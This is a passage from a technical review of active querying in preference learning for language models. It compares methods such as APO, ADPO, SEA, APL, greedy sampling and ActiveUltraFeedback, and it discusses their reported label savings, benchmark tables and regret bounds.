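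APO's reward model was more accurate than the random baseline's at budgets of up to 4,000 labels, whether the labels came in 5 batches or 20. Accuracy was higher with 20 batches than with 5, but more frequent updating may not be the reason. Das and colleagues trained for ten passes after every batch, so the runs with 20 batches also got four times as much training, which could explain the difference. They then gave each method 2,000 labels, tuned Gemma-2B with PPO on about 500 prompts, and scored the answers to 2,000 test prompts with the Mistral reward model. APO won 60:40 again, this time with the same budget as the baseline. The result shows that APO produced a better model from the same number of labels, but not how many labels it would save.

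Other work on fixed pools also supports active querying. Zhao and Jun tested their two algorithms on real preference datasets and synthetic data. They report consistent improvements over existing methods in reward-model accuracy and in best-of-N sampling, where a reward model picks the best of several responses. They leave open how much a better reward model improves the language model tuned on it. They also describe work by Kveton and colleagues (2025), who adapted optimal design to DPO and bounded the error in the estimated reward differences.

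### Letting the model label its own easy pairs

Ji and colleagues tried to save labels by skipping questions instead of searching a pool. Their practical method, Active Direct Preference Optimization (ADPO), requests a label only when the difference between the two responses' DPO-implied rewards is smaller than a threshold Γ in absolute value. Otherwise it trains with the response that has the higher implied reward as the winner. The paper's formula reverses the inequality, but the surrounding text and the label counts fit the rule described here.

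When tuning begins, the policy matches the starting model, so every implied reward difference is zero and ADPO requests a label for every pair. As tuning widens these differences, more pairs exceed the threshold Γ. With Γ set to 1.5, ADPO stops requesting labels for a pair once the model gives one response at least an 82% chance of being preferred.

Ji and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and a dataset of about 62,000 prompts, each with two responses and a stored label that they say came from humans. The baseline was plain DPO on all of the labels. They tested the models on six public benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The table lists TruthfulQA separately from the average of the other five.

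| Method | Labels requested | TruthfulQA | Other five | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 0 | 40.36 | 60.68 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 41.41 | 62.04 | 58.60 |
| DPO | 62,000 | 41.88 | 62.01 | 58.66 |
| ADPO, Γ = 1.0 | 16,000 | 48.41 | 60.06 | 58.12 |
| ADPO, Γ = 1.3 | 24,000 | 47.56 | 60.80 | 58.59 |
| ADPO, Γ = 1.5 | 32,000 | 45.52 | 61.70 | 59.01 |
| ADPO, Γ = 1.8 | 43,000 | 43.20 | 61.92 | 58.80 |
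| ADPO without self-made labels, Γ = 0.8 | 38,000 | 41.39 | 61.87 | 58.46 |
| ADPO without self-made labels, Γ = 1.0 | 40,000 | 41.62 | 61.80 | 58.44 |
| ADPO without self-made labels, Γ = 1.2 | 43,000 | 41.79 | 61.84 | 58.50 |

In their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ji and colleagues claim that ADPO matches DPO with about half the queries. The overall averages support this, since ADPO scores 59.01 with 32,000 labels and DPO scores 58.66 with 62,000.

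But all of that advantage comes from TruthfulQA. On the other five benchmarks, ADPO scores 0.31 points below DPO on average, and its score falls as it requests fewer labels. With 16,000 labels, it scores lower on those five than the model did before any preference tuning, mainly because its GSM8K score drops from 27.9 to 20.4. Stopping DPO at 35,700 labels lowered its score by only 0.06 points, so a developer could have saved over 40% of the labels without active querying.

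The last three rows are the closest to APPO, which also learns nothing from the rounds it skips. All three score below early-stopped DPO despite using more labels, so the gain seems to come from the labels that the model makes for itself. Training on these labels also reduces the number ADPO requests from 40,000 to 16,000 at a threshold of 1.0, presumably because it widens the model's reward differences. The comparison with plain DPO lacks a fairer baseline that requests labels for a random half of the pairs and lets the model label the rest. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of APPO does not apply to ADPO.

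### Choosing responses from a changing model

APO and ADPO work with responses that have already been collected. If the model can write new responses during tuning, the learner has far more pairs to choose from and can request labels for the kind of answer the model gives now. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a system called SEA around this idea in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*.

SEA fits an ensemble of reward models, small networks that share one frozen language model and differ in their random starting weights. Members tend to agree where the labels have settled a question and to disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. For each prompt, SEA does the following:

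1. Sample several candidate responses from the current policy.
2. Pick one member of the ensemble at random and take the candidate that it scores highest.
3. As the second response, take the candidate for which the members disagree most about its chance against the first.
4. Request a label, then update the ensemble and the policy.

Step 2 is Thompson sampling, a bandit method from 1933. It occasionally chooses a response that looks poor on average if some plausible reward model ranks it first, and does so less often as evidence against that response builds up.

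Liu and colleagues tested SEA on a summarization task with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. A reward model supplied the labels, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The main baseline was passive online DPO, which also updates the policy as labels arrive but doesn't select which two sampled responses to compare. SEA did better at all three sizes and reached the same win rates with two to five times fewer labels.

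This is a better test of active querying than a comparison with offline training, since both methods learn from on-policy responses. But SEA has the added advantage of training the policy on extra pairs labeled by members of the ensemble, much as ADPO uses its own verdicts. An ablation on the 1-billion-parameter model separates the two effects. Liu and colleagues compared two variants that each learned a policy and an ensemble, and used the ensemble to pick the best of several responses at test time. The variants differed only in whether they chose their comparisons actively. The active variant reached higher win rates, and adding the ensemble's labels raised them further. Of the experiments described so far, this one gives the clearest evidence that the choice of comparisons has an effect of its own.

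A second comparison shows that the best rule for choosing pairs depends on the goal. It tested three rules: querying the most uncertain pair, as APO does; using Thompson sampling for both responses; and SEA's mixture of the two. Thompson sampling for both responses gave the best responses during collection, which would matter if the labelers were live users. The mixture gave the best final policy, followed by the uncertainty rule. Two good responses tend to be similar, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the policy learns little from such pairs.

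Not every active method produces this saving. APL, which selects pairs by DPO's implied reward difference, learned much faster than passive online DPO at 1 billion parameters, but at 6.9 billion the two performed almost the same. XPO, which adds a term to the DPO loss to encourage exploration, helped slightly at the smallest size and fell short at the larger ones. When Liu and colleagues replaced the reward model with GPT-4o-mini as a judge, the results became noisier, and APL's early lead over passive online DPO disappeared before the end of training.

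An algorithm with a stronger theoretical guarantee does not necessarily save many more labels. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) introduces SE-POPO, an online algorithm whose label count grows polynomially with the range of rewards, whereas earlier bounds grow exponentially. In practice, SE-POPO matched and sometimes outperformed passive and active baselines.

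Several other methods leave the policy unchanged and use active querying only to learn a better reward model. According to Liu and colleagues, Melo and colleagues (2024) select from a fixed pool using a score that combines how unpredictable the label is with how much of that unpredictability comes from a lack of data. The distinction matters because people may split evenly on a pair no matter how many labels a developer buys. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla and colleagues used Thompson sampling for both responses. Liu and colleagues' ablation included a variant of that design in which a learned ensemble picks among a fixed policy's responses. The variant stopped improving once the ensemble had converged, because the policy never produced better responses.

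### A tenfold saving at 9 billion parameters

Three of the four researchers behind *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* later worked on a system that also updates the policy. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind and report the largest saving so far. Their pool had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, math and science. The labeler was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It converted its scores into a BTL probability and sampled each label from it, so it sometimes chose the response with the lower score, unlike the labelers for SEA and the film reviews.

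They compared four ways of collecting labels and tuning the model:

- Offline: collect all responses from the starting model, fit a reward model, then tune the policy.
- Periodic: do the same in stages of 25,600 labels, collecting new responses from the latest policy each time.
- Online: update the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels, choosing two of sixteen sampled responses at random for each comparison.
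- Information-directed: update in the same way, but choose the two responses whose comparison is expected to be most informative.

To find the most informative pair, Asghari and colleagues use an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of the reward model. Each network gives its own probability that one response beats the other, and the system picks the pair for which these probabilities vary most. If Δ is the estimated reward difference, then for small uncertainties

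Var[σ(Δ)] ≈ σ′(Δ)² · Var(Δ).

The factor σ′(Δ)², which APO's rule lacks, lowers the priority of pairs whose outcome is nearly certain. If two pairs have equally uncertain reward differences, a near-tie scores about 200 times as high as a pair with a difference of 4.

In one of their examples, a prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where any preference would be about wording. The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral.", where the label shows which answer is right. Random selection will sometimes pick pairs like the first, and the developer pays just as much to label them.

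The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work at two to five times. They also helped the offline baseline by keeping the version of its policy with the highest win rate on a set of test prompts.

But the tenfold figure reflects both exploration and online updating. An offline learner collects preferences only on the starting model's responses, even after tuning could have produced better ones. Periodic collection reduces this problem without choosing which responses to compare, and Asghari and colleagues note that shorter periods help more. Their online method reduces it further and has other advantages over the offline baseline. It trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen responses, and it adds a small positive constant, the "affirmative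 nudge", to every reinforcement signal. Without the nudge, performance collapsed after a number of batches unless they lowered the learning rate, which also reduced performance.

The online method picks its pairs at random, so it is the random baseline for active querying. It differs from the information-directed method in how it chooses the two responses and in the reward model's final layers, but changing those layers did not help the other methods. The information-directed method reached higher win rates, so exploration did contribute. Asghari and colleagues show this contribution only as a gap between two curves, not as a number of labels saved. They conclude that online learning and exploration each bring enormous gains, but the tenfold saving comes from the two combined.

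Their abstract also projects a thousandfold gain, with 1 million labels matching a billion offline labels. This comes from fitting the curve

w(n) = 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates of each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. The offline curve has to extend from about 200,000 labels to a billion, a factor of 5,000. Under this formula, the number of offline labels needed to match the information-directed method grows as a power of the number that method uses, and the two claims together imply an exponent of about 2.2. If the exponent were 1.8, the projected gain at 1 million labels would be about 230 instead of 1,000. The measured tenfold saving is much better supported, although outside researchers may struggle to repeat it, since Asghari and colleagues say that they do not give enough detail to reproduce their results.

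Their system also takes its prompts in random order and selects only the responses, so none of the tenfold saving comes from finding rare or neglected prompts. Asghari and colleagues list prompt selection, the choice that Das and colleagues consider most wasteful, as future work.

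## The case that random sampling is hard to beat

In the experiments by Asghari and colleagues, a method that picked pairs at random did much better than offline training, because it kept updating the model and collected labels on the model's latest responses. People who think random sampling is hard to beat think this accounts for most of the benefit. They argue that once labelers compare responses from the current model, a random pair is nearly as useful as a carefully chosen one and takes almost no computation to choose.

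### Random and selected pairs in online DPO

The most direct evidence comes from *Random Is Hard to Beat*, by Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), who tuned four open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B) with online DPO. In each run, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt, a program labels some of the pairs of responses, and the policy trains on the labels. The active and random runs had the same prompts, starting model, labeling budget and number of training steps, and differed only in which pairs the program labeled.

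The experiments covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following, with 10,000 examples for each. In some runs the labels came from one of three reward models, the small and weak DeBERTa, the much stronger Skywork, or Beaver, which is specialized for safety. In others they came from a judge in the GPT-5 family. Oh and colleagues measured how often the labeler preferred the tuned model's responses to the starting model's, and how much tuning changed the model's average score on seven standard benchmarks. They ran every combination with three random seeds.

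The active method is Active Preference Learning (APL), from Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. It selects in two stages:

1. Rank the prompts by the entropy of the policy's responses, a measure of how varied they are, and keep the highest.
2. Among pairs of responses to these prompts, request labels where DPO's implied rewards differ most.

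The second stage does the opposite of Ji and colleagues' ADPO, which requests labels only when the implied rewards are close. Muldrew and colleagues want to find pairs that the policy ranks confidently but wrongly, since DPO changes the policy most on these. DPO weights each update by the probability, under the policy's implied rewards, that the losing response would be preferred. With an implied reward difference of 2, the weight is 0.88 if the label contradicts the policy and 0.12 if it agrees. For a near-tie, it is about 0.5 either way.

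A pair with a large difference therefore has a higher average weight than a near-tie only if the policy ranks such pairs wrongly more than half the time. This is plausible early in tuning but less so as the policy learns. The size of an update also depends on how different the two responses are, so the rule may help for a reason other than the intended one.

Oh and colleagues report results for 27 combinations of task, model and labeler. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of them, and APL in the other 10. In six of those 10, the random runs lost more than 9 points on the benchmarks on average, which suggests that at least one run broke down. In the other four, APL led by 2 percentage points or less.

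With GPT-5-family judges, random selection won all six comparisons. The table gives means and standard deviations over the three seeds, with win rates in percent and benchmark changes in points.

| Task and model | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, APL | Benchmarks, random | Benchmarks, APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5 ± 2.9 | 78.5 ± 5.2 | +0.06 ± 0.24 | +1.18 ± 0.15 |
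| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 1.0 | +0.48 ± 0.30 | +0.71 ± 0.17 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5 ± 2.2 | 65.1 ± 3.1 | +0.33 ± 0.10 | +0.79 ± 0.05 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4 ± 1.3 | 49.1 ± 1.5 | +0.31 ± 0.05 | −0.04 ± 0.06 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1 ± 2.7 | 51.6 ± 1.4 | −0.09 ± 0.27 | −0.06 ± 0.01 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7 ± 0.1 | 49.0 ± 0.9 | +0.09 ± 0.10 | +0.05 ± 0.03 |

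Oh and colleagues conclude that APL offers little or no benefit, but these figures are worse for APL than that conclusion implies. With GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano as judges, Qwen2.5-7B did no better after tuning on APL's pairs than before. On harmlessness, APL had lower win rates than random sampling but slightly better benchmark scores. Both results may arise because APL changes the model less, since the model already ranks many of APL's pairs correctly and those pairs produce small updates. If so, a developer could get a similar effect from random pairs by lowering the learning rate.

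APL also needs much more computation. One cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy took 180.93 seconds on an Nvidia H200 processor, 20.2 times as long as the 8.95 seconds with random selection. These times don't include human labeling.

### Collapses and the Gemma-2B exception

A high win rate did not always mean a better model. When DeBERTa labeled the harmlessness data, Qwen3-1.7B reached a 97.9% win rate with randomly chosen pairs, but its benchmark average fell by 5.33 ± 1.50 points. With pairs chosen by APL, the win rate was 96.7% and the benchmark average fell by 2.07 ± 0.87 points. In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver, the average response shrank from 206 characters to 4 by step 300, and from step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. The tuned model's win rate under Beaver was still above 70%.

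Oh and colleagues say APL helped most with Gemma-2B on harmlessness, because it avoided such collapses there. But collapses also occurred elsewhere, and the next table lists every combination in which either method lost more than 9 benchmark points on average.

| Task and labeler | Model | Random | APL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |
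| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | −11.54 ± 16.03 | −0.88 ± 0.95 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | +1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |
| Instructions, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | −10.44 ± 17.88 | −0.68 ± 0.72 |
| Instructions, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | −9.44 ± 15.78 | −9.50 ± 14.57 |
| Instructions, Skywork | Gemma-2B | −9.63 ± 17.11 | −9.40 ± 16.83 |

The large standard deviations suggest that a few runs account for most of these losses. For Gemma-2B with Beaver, the figures in the first row would result if two random-selection runs barely changed and one lost about 28 points. If each APL run had the same one-in-three chance of collapse, all three would still avoid it 30% of the time. In the fourth row, by contrast, APL collapsed while random selection gained, and in the last two rows both methods collapsed. APL may make collapses rarer, but three seeds are too few to establish that.

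### What the experiment leaves untested

Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, APL, and no theorem covers it. APL queries the pair with the largest estimated reward difference, however certain the estimate is, whereas APO queries the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule tends to avoid the pairs APL selects. Oh and colleagues' results are evidence against a popular heuristic, but they can't refute the theorems, because the experiments didn't use the selection rules the theorems analyze. The experiments also didn't include models above 7 billion parameters, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge.

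Oh and colleagues suggest two reasons why random selection does so well. On-policy responses may already be varied and relevant enough that almost any pair is useful, and modern pretrained models may need so little adjustment that better data hardly helps. They did not test the first reason by comparing on-policy responses with a fixed pool.

Other experiments suggest that on-policy responses do not fully explain the result. Muldrew and colleagues also generated responses from the latest policy but found that APL helped. They tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and a Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge and nine random seeds. The table shows win rates in percent for random selection, the second stage of APL alone, and both stages.

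| Task | Labels | Random | Largest reward difference | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 76 | 82 | 81 |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88 | 90 | 92 |
| Summaries | 256 | 55 | 56 | 55 |
| Summaries | 512 | 56 | 60 | 59 |

Entropy alone did about as well as random selection. Adding it to the reward difference gave no consistent gain, so Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the reward difference alone. Oh and colleagues tested the two-stage version. After the first 128 labels the methods did not clearly differ, as expected, because DPO's implied rewards are all zero before tuning.

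Liu, Chen and colleagues' tests of SEA are more informative because they included both kinds of active querying. At 6.9 billion parameters, APL did no better than passive online DPO, while SEA still saved labels. All of these methods used on-policy responses, so the selection rule probably matters more than Oh and colleagues allow. Oh and colleagues' second reason has a similar problem, since Asghari and colleagues found that choosing pairs actively gave a further gain when training a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

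### Earlier negative results

Random sampling was already a strong baseline before language models became the main use of preference learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on comparisons of one- to two-second video clips. They normally used an ensemble of three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and requested labels for the pairs on which the ensemble disagreed most.

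Christiano and colleagues then replaced this rule, which chose pairs by disagreement, with random selection. They used 700 simulated labels and averaged five runs in the robot tasks, and used 5,500 simulated labels and averaged three runs in the Atari games. They report that choosing pairs by disagreement made performance worse in some tasks. According to Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, it helped in about three quarters of the tasks.

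Collecting labels only at the start of training caused more serious failures. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips, and the player exploited what was missing. Comparisons collected during training would have covered the new behavior, even if the developer had chosen them at random.

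In simulated control, *LEMUR* (2026) also found a modest gain from picking the most uncertain pairs in a pool ten times as large, rather than picking pairs at random. Random selection still achieved most of the possible return, and clip length mattered more than which clips the learner chose.

Gleave and Irving tried active querying on language reward models. They used stored human judgments of summaries, so a method could choose among about 93,000 existing comparisons but could not create new ones. For each label, it considered 16 random comparisons and took the one it ranked highest. Their main model had 417 million parameters, with a budget of 4,096 labels and five seeds. They tested three rules:

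- Choose the comparison whose predicted outcome is closest to 50:50.
- Choose the comparison on which an ensemble disagrees most.
- Pick one ensemble member at random and choose the comparison that it scores highest.

None of the three methods did significantly better than random selection. Gleave and Irving suspected that the 50:50 rule mostly selected pairs on which people disagree, where one more label is mainly noise. Ensemble disagreement should avoid this problem, because models trained on enough labels can all predict that people are about equally likely to prefer either response.

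To find out why disagreement didn't help, they fitted a model to all the human labels and used it as a simulated labeler. Because they knew its exact probabilities, they could measure the ensemble's true error on each pair. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for an ensemble of three and at most 0.36 for an ensemble of 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. They suspect the members were too similar, because all started from the same pretrained model and differed mainly in their final layer and their sample of the labels.

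A gain would be hard to detect in this test for two reasons. The pool of summaries may have contained few very informative pairs, as Gleave and Irving note. The 417-million-parameter reward model was also weak. Even when trained on all the labels, it agreed with people on only 61.8% of test comparisons, so better selection had little room to improve on random guessing.

Later work casts doubt on the shared-pretraining explanation. SEA and Asghari and colleagues' system both use ensembles whose members share one language model, and both gained from active selection. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares common methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, reports that model size and initialization affected performance most. A poor result with one ensemble is therefore weak evidence about uncertainty estimates in general.

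### How a penalty can replace exploration

There is also a theoretical case against deliberate exploration. In an ordinary bandit problem, a greedy learner always picks the response with the highest estimated reward. If bad luck makes the best response look poor early on, the learner can stop trying it and never correct the estimate. Most bandit algorithms prevent this by adding a bonus for responses whose value is uncertain.

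Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that the penalty for moving away from the starting model can make the bonus unnecessary. With rewards between 0 and 1, the formula for the best policy that underlies DPO implies that, for every prompt and response,

e^(−1/β) ≤ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ≤ e^(1/β).

If β is 1 and the starting model gives a response a probability of 10%, every candidate for the best policy gives it between 3.7% and 27%. A greedy learner that underestimates this response will therefore still produce it. The learner also does not need to search for an excellent response that the starting model gives once in a billion attempts. Because of the penalty, even the best policy would give that response less than three times in a billion, so finding it would have almost no value.

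Wu and colleagues' algorithm draws a random prompt in each round, takes one response from the current policy and one from the starting model, and requests a label. It then fits a reward function to all the labels and switches to the best policy for that function, without adding a bonus. Its regret under the penalized objective grows like

e^(1/β) · D · log T,

where D is the eluder dimension, which also appears in the bound for AURORA.

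The logarithm comes from how errors in the reward estimate affect the policy. With a penalty, a small error shifts the probabilities only slightly, whereas without one even a tiny error can make the learner switch entirely from the best response to another. Since the penalized learner is near the top of a smooth curve, its loss is proportional to the square of the error. If the error after t labels is about 1/√t, its square is about 1/t. Over 10,000 rounds, the squares add up to about 10, while the errors themselves add up to about 200.

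The proof must also relate errors on responses from the starting model, which the labels cover, to errors on responses from the best policy. The two policies' probabilities can differ by a factor of up to e^(1/β), which is why that factor appears in the bound. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result without the BTL assumption, so preferences may be cyclic. The goal is then a policy that no other policy beats under the penalized objective.

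Their result for a fixed dataset is closer to the random baseline. It requires the labeled pairs to cover the starting model's responses. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the distributions of the first and second responses in the data, the coverage number is

C = max over x, y₁, y₂ of [ π₀(y₁|x) · π₀(y₂|x) / ( μ₁(y₁|x) · μ₂(y₂|x) ) ].

C is large if the starting model often produces some pair of responses that the data rarely contain. Wu and colleagues define μ₁ and μ₂ by the responses in the dataset. Taken literally, this makes C infinite whenever a possible response is missing, and no dataset can contain every response a language model could produce. The condition makes more sense if μ₁ and μ₂ are the distributions the developer drew the responses from. Drawing both responses from the starting model then gives C = 1, the smallest possible value.

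Under BTL, the learned policy is within ε of the best penalized value once the number of labels reaches

(6/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · C · log(N/δ) / ε,

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Labeling random pairs from the starting model is therefore enough, and the number of labels grows only like 1/ε.

But the guarantee weakens quickly as β shrinks. The factor in front of C · log(N/δ)/ε is about 120 when β is 1 and about 80 billion when β is 0.1. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, note that the best values for InstructGPT were around 0.01 to 0.02. If rewards ranged from 0 to 1, a β of 0.02 would let the best policy raise a response's probability by a factor of up to e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹. A response that the starting model almost never gives could then become the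 most common one, so finding it would matter again. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than the methods with a bonus, but they used five features, six possible responses and a β of 1, so the penalty had a strong effect.

Wu and colleagues' theorems are also consistent with Das and colleagues' example of a rare prompt that random sampling misses, because the two papers measure different losses. Wu and colleagues measure the average loss over prompts drawn at random, while Das and colleagues measure the loss at the worst prompt.

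### The case for designed exploration

Li and Yan study the case where the penalty is weak and rewards can differ widely. They agree that existing exploration bonuses can be wasteful, but attribute the waste to how comparisons are chosen rather than to exploration itself.

One of their examples concerns VPO, an online algorithm that adds an exploration bonus and draws both responses from the current policy. One of the three possible responses has a reward of 1, and the other two have a reward of 0. If the first rounds happen to miss the good response, the bonus can steer the policy toward the two bad ones, whose rewards relative to the good one remain uncertain. The algorithm then keeps comparing the bad responses with each other, which doesn't reduce that uncertainty. If the largest reward the algorithm considers possible is 10β, there is at least a 16% chance that this lasts for about 11,000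 rounds.

Li and Yan show that the seemingly natural remedy of comparing the current policy's response with one from the starting model can also fail. Wu and colleagues' greedy algorithm forms its pairs this way. Suppose three responses have rewards of 10, 8 and 0, and the starting model gives each of the first two a probability of 1 in 10,000. The current policy soon favors the two good responses, but the starting model almost always supplies the bad one. The policy's response wins nearly every time, so the labels don't show which of the two good responses is better.

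In this example, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that none of the first 1,000 labels helps separate the two. If none does, the policy divides its answers about equally between them and, with β at 0.1, loses about 0.93 per round under the penalized objective. Li and Yan's general bound is much weaker, guaranteeing a loss of at least 0.01 per round with a probability of at least 1/64, for up to 10,000 rounds in this case.

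Their proof applies to algorithms with an exploration bonus, but removing the bonus would not make these labels more informative. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' theorem, which assumes rewards between 0 and 1. The better response then wins at most 73% of the time, so even a comparison with a poor response gives some information about how good the other response is.

Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the latest policy with one from the policy before it. As the policies improve, both responses tend to be good, and the labels help distinguish between them. They keep a bonus, but it now favors reward functions that promise a large improvement over the latest policy instead of over a fixed one. If K measures how strongly the starting model can favor a clearly worse response over a better one, the main term in their regret bound grows like

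K^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

times a polynomial in the number of possible responses, the largest reward and log T. With β at 0.02, the exponent of T is about 0.505, close to the usual square root, and a K of 10,000 contributes a factor of only 1.2.

Li and Yan prove their result for a single prompt and leave the extension to many prompts for future work. The polynomial factor is also a problem, because a language model can produce an enormous number of responses. Like Wu and colleagues' greedy algorithm, their method draws both responses at random rather than searching a pool for the most informative pair. The two methods differ mainly in which policies generate the responses and in how they fit the reward function.

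## The case that the theorems optimise the wrong quantity

A learner with low regret has to pick good responses most of the time, so as it improves, labelers increasingly compare one good response with another. Researchers who hold the third view argue that a language model learns little from being tuned on such comparisons, even if the learner satisfies its regret bound.

### Nine selection rules on the same prompts

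Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared nine ways of choosing pairs on about 60,000 prompts. The responses came from 30 open models in 12 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Their system works through the prompts in batches of 64:

1. Each of the 30 models writes a response to each prompt.
2. An ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen reward model scores every response. The average score is the estimated reward, and the disagreement between the networks sets an upper and a lower bound around it.
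3. A selection rule picks two responses to each prompt.
4. A judge, Qwen3-235B, grades both from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and labels the one with the higher average as preferred.
5. The ensemble trains on the labels collected so far.

Three of the rules come from the dueling bandit literature. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) chooses both responses by Thompson sampling. MaxMinLCB chooses the response with the best worst-case chance of winning and pairs it with the response most likely to beat it. DTS and MaxMinLCB have regret guarantees. InfoMax chooses the pair with the most uncertain outcome and has a bound on the number of labels it needs to find the best response.

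Two new rules are instead designed to select pairs of responses with large reward differences. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) pairs the best response under one random draw of plausible rewards with the worst under another. DeltaUCB selects the pair with the highest optimistic estimate of one response's chance of beating the other.

The other four rules do not use the ensemble. One picks pairs at random. UltraFeedback's rule has the judge score four random responses, then pairs the best with one of the others. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen uses no labels and always treats a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's answer as better than a 0.6-billion-parameter one's.

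Melikidze and colleagues tuned the same 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on each set of pairs with DPO. They averaged its gains on four benchmarks: GSM8K, TruthfulQA, IFEval (which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions) and AlpacaEval 2 (in which a judge compares the model's answers with a reference model's). They also trained a separate reward model on each set and tested it on RewardBench 2. A gain of 0.01 is one percentage point.

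| Rule | Judge's score, preferred | Judge's score, rejected | Gain after DPO | Gain of reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DTS | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| UltraFeedback's rule | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
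| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | 0.111 | 0.318 |

After DPO, all three bandit rules gained less than random selection, while DRTS and DeltaUCB gained more than twice as much as random selection. These differences are larger than 0.008, below which Melikidze and colleagues treat differences as noise. On three other sets of prompts, the bandit rules gained 0.008 to 0.020, random selection 0.033 to 0.052, and DRTS and DeltaUCB 0.088 to 0.114. The tuned model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 random pairs.

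AlpacaEval 2 accounts for much of the advantage, but the ranking is the same without it. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was 0.083 for DRTS, 0.067 for DeltaUCB, 0.036 for random selection, and at most 0.019 for a bandit rule. The main figures for the new rules are probably a little high. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the process with five random seeds, DRTS averaged 0.114 and DeltaUCB 0.101, both still far above random selection.

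The reward-model results are less clear. InfoMax beat random selection by 0.019, within the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues count as noise. It was ahead on two other prompt sets, by 0.021 and 0.031, and behind on a third, by 0.054. Over five seeds, DRTS and DeltaUCB averaged 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as random selection at 0.278. DeltaQwen, the best rule for DPO, produced by far the worst reward model. Theorems such as APO's bound the error of a reward estimate, so the reward-model benchmark is a closer test of them than DPO performance. On that benchmark, the rule most like APO did about as well as random selection.

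The judge's scores help explain the DPO results. DTS and MaxMinLCB found strong answers, but the rejected answers in their pairs were almost as strong. InfoMax also failed, but because its preferred answers were worse than those in random pairs. The large models reliably scored close to 5, which left little uncertainty, so InfoMax mostly selected small models, which sometimes answered well but often did not.

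The new rules depend on having weak answers available. With only the 15 largest models in the pool, DRTS gained 0.017, compared with 0.112 for the full pool in the same test. A pool of five large and five small models was enough for a gain of 0.090. A developer who collects responses only from the current policy may not have such large differences to choose from. APL also selects for large differences, but among one model's own responses, and Oh and colleagues found that it rarely beat random selection.

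### The delta learning hypothesis

DRTS and DeltaUCB are based on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, in which Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can improve by learning from pairs in which neither response is better than what it already writes, provided that one is better than the other. More exactly, they propose that for some natural pairs, imitating the preferred response would not help the model, but preference tuning on the pair makes the model's own responses better than the preferred one.

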